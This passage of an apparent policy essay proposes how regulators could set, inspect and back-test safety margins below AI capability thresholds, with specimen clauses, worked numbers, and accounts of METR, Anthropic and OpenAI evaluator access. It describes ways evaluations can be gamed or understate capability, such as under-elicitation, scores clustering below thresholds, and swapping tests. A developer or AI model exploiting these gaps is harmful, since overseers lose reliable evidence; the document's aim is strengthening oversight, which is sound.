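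Watnick and Beaumont want EPA to consult its child-health experts routinely, use more independent studies, publish a general policy on its decisions and keep a running list of the decisions in which it applied the children's factor. These proposals would transfer well to AI, where the most useful list would show every departure from the default margin and the reason for it. If three-quarters of models received a smaller margin, outsiders could see whether developers had improved their tests or the regulator had become lenient.

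Such a list would have to leave out some details. Several experts told GAO that confidential business information made EPA's decisions hard to check, although EPA said it rarely relied on such data. AI test results can also reveal how to misuse a model. Independent reviewers with full access could examine the evidence the public cannot see.

The pace of AI releases is the main obstacle to copying EPA's approach. EPA can keep using a good study of a pesticide for years because the chemical doesn't change, while a developer would need new evidence for each major model. The default margin should therefore apply until the regulator approves a different one. Otherwise a developer could release a model under a narrow margin and replace it before any court had ruled. But an understaffed regulator would then delay harmless models, so the regulator would need a deadline for its decisions and enough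 specialists to meet it.

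## Writing the requirement and checking that it was kept

An inspector can check a margin only if the rule states exactly what to measure and what happens next, no matter who chooses the margin. The three clauses below are illustrations, not text from any law. They use the red line of 60 and the 26.5-point margin from the worked example, which put the alert threshold at 33.5.

### Three specimen clauses

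> *Illustration A: fixed margin.* The developer must test a model as Annex 1 describes before letting most of its staff or anyone outside the company use it. If the score plus 26.5 points is 60 or more, the developer must also apply the safeguards in Annex 2 before allowing that use.

> *Illustration B: default margin, adjustable on evidence.* Clause A applies, but the regulator may change the margin for a developer or a model if measurements show that a different one is needed to keep the chance of a miss at 10%. Until the regulator decides, the existing margin applies.

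> *Illustration C: margin tied to elicitation.* Clause A applies, with a margin of 26.5 points after standard testing and 8 points after worst-case elicitation. If a model scores 25 or more in standard testing, the developer must also carry out worst-case elicitation, and Clause A then applies to that score instead of the standard one. The developer must report every score.

Suppose a new model scores 32 in standard testing, just below the alert threshold, and 47 in worst-case elicitation. The developer's last six models improved more after release than it had forecast, so the regulator has already widened the developer's margin to 34.6 under clause B.

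| Clause | Calculation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 32 + 26.5 = 58.5 | Passes with no further testing |
| B | 32 + 34.6 = 66.6 | Crosses, so the safeguards apply |
| C | 47 + 8 = 55 | Passes after worst-case elicitation |

Clause A is the easiest to apply, but the model would still pass it if worst-case elicitation raised its score to 54. The model would then fail Clause C, because 54 + 8 = 62.

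The model fails under clause B because of the developer's record, which is only indirect evidence about this model. The developer could submit its worst-case result and ask for a smaller margin. A measured gain of 15 points plus the 8-point allowance would support a margin of 23, and the model would pass at 55, as it does under clause C. The developer would have to keep the safeguards in place until the regulator agreed.

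### What the annexes must define

| Term | What the rule should state | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The edition, tasks, scoring and number of attempts | The developer switches to a test on which its model scores lower |
| Unit | Points on that edition, and whether the score or the top of its error range counts | Two inspectors reach different results from the same data |
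| Model version | The exact version tested, without refusals, and which changes require a new test | The developer tests a weaker version than the one people use |
| Date | The deadline for the test and when the result expires | Staff use the model for months before anyone tests it |
| Elicitation record | Tools, token budget, fine-tuning, staff time and every score, including discarded ones | Nobody can repeat the test or see how hard the testers tried |
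| Consequence | The safeguards, when they start and who may lift them | A crossing leads only to a discussion |

Developers that write their own rules can start from METR's template framework. An older version, which METR based mainly on the third draft of the European code, has detailed language on margins. In it, the developer promises to set numerical margins where it can calibrate a test well, and to size them by the severity of the risk and the past accuracy of its evaluations. Where it cannot, it relies on expert judgement, cautious milestones and more elicitation. It also promises to document its reasons and review the margins regularly.

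The template gives no number and no method of calibration, so a company could adopt its language without giving an inspector a limit to check. It also suggests stating margins as percentages, which works badly for test scores. With a red line of 60, a 44% margin is about 26 points. If the test's designers added 100 to every score, the red line would be 160 and the margin would grow to about 70 points, even though the model had not changed.

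A later version of METR's template states one cyber threshold in a form an inspector could test. A model reaches the threshold if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours.

### The inspection

An inspector could check any of the three clauses in four steps:

1. Obtain the justification for the margin, including the errors it covers, the measurements behind it and any internal criticism.
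2. Rerun a sample of the tests with different elicitation.
3. Compare the developer's past margins with the gains that people later found.
4. Review every change to a test, margin or threshold, with its date, its reasons and the scores of the models then in development.

Companies have already given outsiders some of the material for the first step. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic risk report, the company shared the unredacted text, a draft internal review and the evidence it had used to rule that Claude Opus 4 was below a higher autonomy threshold. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. On a standard checklist for margins, developers could state what the largest unelicited gain was and which test results they left out.

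For the second step, the inspector should focus on tasks the model failed, since missed capability would show up there. Suppose the model solved 32 of 100 tasks. The inspector picks 30 of the 68 failures at random and reruns them with better tools and a larger token budget, and the model solves 9. Some of those successes may be luck, so the inspector also reruns the 30 tasks with the developer's original setup, and the model solves 2. The new elicitation therefore accounts for about 7 successes in 30. At that rate, it would add about 16 successes across all 68 failures, raising the model's score by 16 points. With a sample this small, the true figure could be about 8 points higher or lower, but even 24 points would be within the 26.5-point margin.

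If a model has crossed the line, the inspector must also check that the safeguards were working. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier.

### Back-testing the margin

The third step is a back-test, which compares past forecasts with what happened later. The table shows the invented developer's last six models. The developer forecast a typical missed gain of 13.9 points for each model and used the 26.5-point margin, which is expected to be too small for one model in ten.

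| Model | Forecast gain | Gain found within a year | Difference | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 | 10 | −3.9 | No |
| 2 | 13.9 | 18 | +4.1 | No |
| 3 | 13.9 | 23 | +9.1 | No |
| 4 | 13.9 | 20 | +6.1 | No |
| 5 | 13.9 | 32 | +18.1 | Yes |
| 6 | 13.9 | 29 | +15.1 | Yes |
| Average | 13.9 | 22 | +8.1 | |

Two of the six gains exceeded the margin. Even if the forecasts were right, two or more would do so about 11% of the time. The average is more informative because it uses the size of every gain. If the forecasts were right, the average of six gains would be 8 or more points above the forecast only about 2% of the time. The regulator therefore has good reason to add 8.1 points to the margin, raising it to the 34.6 used under clause B.

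Later testers must use the same test and the same version of the model. Every model also needs the same period of outside use, or the newest ones will seem to have gained least.

The regulator should be slower to narrow a margin than to widen it. A large observed gain proves that the test missed something, but a small one may only mean that nobody tried hard to find more. If the six gains had averaged 6 points, making the forecasts look about as wrong in the other direction, the regulator should have narrowed the margin only if independent testers had tried worst-case elicitation and still found little.

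A lack of misses is an especially weak reason to narrow the margin. Even if the true miss rate were 10%, a developer would have about a 53% chance of seeing no misses in six models. The developer would need 29 models without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 10%. A regulator could build such a record sooner by pooling results from several developers that use the same test, although their errors might be related.

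One extreme result can justify acting sooner. Under the developer's forecast, fewer than 1 in 1,000 models should show a gain of 45 points. A regulator that sees such a gain should widen the margin while it investigates the cause.

### Warning signs

Scores that cluster just below the alert threshold are a reason to rerun more tests. Suppose eight models all score within 3 points below the threshold. If scores this close were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of all eight falling below would be 1 in 256. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a developer stopping training early to stay below the threshold, and its training records should show whether it did.

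Anthropic had a close call of this kind in August 2026, when it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a private version of the same document, called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

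In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. No available measure is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A rule that used the top of the error range would have treated the models as having crossed the threshold.

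Falling test effort is another sign, even if the fall is only relative. A developer that kept the same token budget for two years would be testing less thoroughly by the end, because newer models gain more from larger budgets.

An inspector should also look closely when a developer replaces a test soon after a model crosses the line set for that test. Sometimes the developer has to replace the test. According to the same commentary on the August report, models had saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research. The developer should still run both tests on the same model at least once.

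The clearest warning sign is a developer raising a threshold without new evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to modify or otherwise get around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He would rather they honoured it even then. A company may be right that its threshold was badly placed, but it should apply the old threshold to the current model and the new one to the next.

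### Who could check a margin now

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers for this work. It receives model reports and can evaluate models itself, so it could start on three of the four steps now.

Back-testing the forecasts would be harder, because the six-monthly updates cover only a developer's most capable models. If a successor replaces a model after four months, the developer may never have to send an update on the older model. The AI Office would then have the original forecast but no routine record of later gains. It could ask developers to repeat the original test on older models a year after release.

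Evaluators inside the companies can see more, but the companies set the terms. METR assessed Anthropic's research for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They neither asked for nor got access to try unreleased models, as Brinsa reports, so they could not have rerun tests on them. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

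METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement. METR had the right to disclose that redactions affected its findings, and anyone inspecting safety margins would need at least the same right.

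In October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

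OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their published tasks concern alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so none of them is assigned to check a margin below a capability threshold. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that will let METR run elicitation experiments on versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

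OpenAI's conditions are tighter than Anthropic's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research, which has six people at OpenAI for four months, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

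Some of these limits would matter less if companies made claims that outsiders could test. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify. She is writing about loss of control, where measurement is especially difficult. A stated margin on a named test would be a claim that outsiders could verify, and an evaluator could report whether the developer had kept the margin without revealing how the model was trained.

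Even that result might not reach the public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If a similar agreement covered margins, the committee would learn that an unreleased model had crossed its alert threshold, but the public would not.
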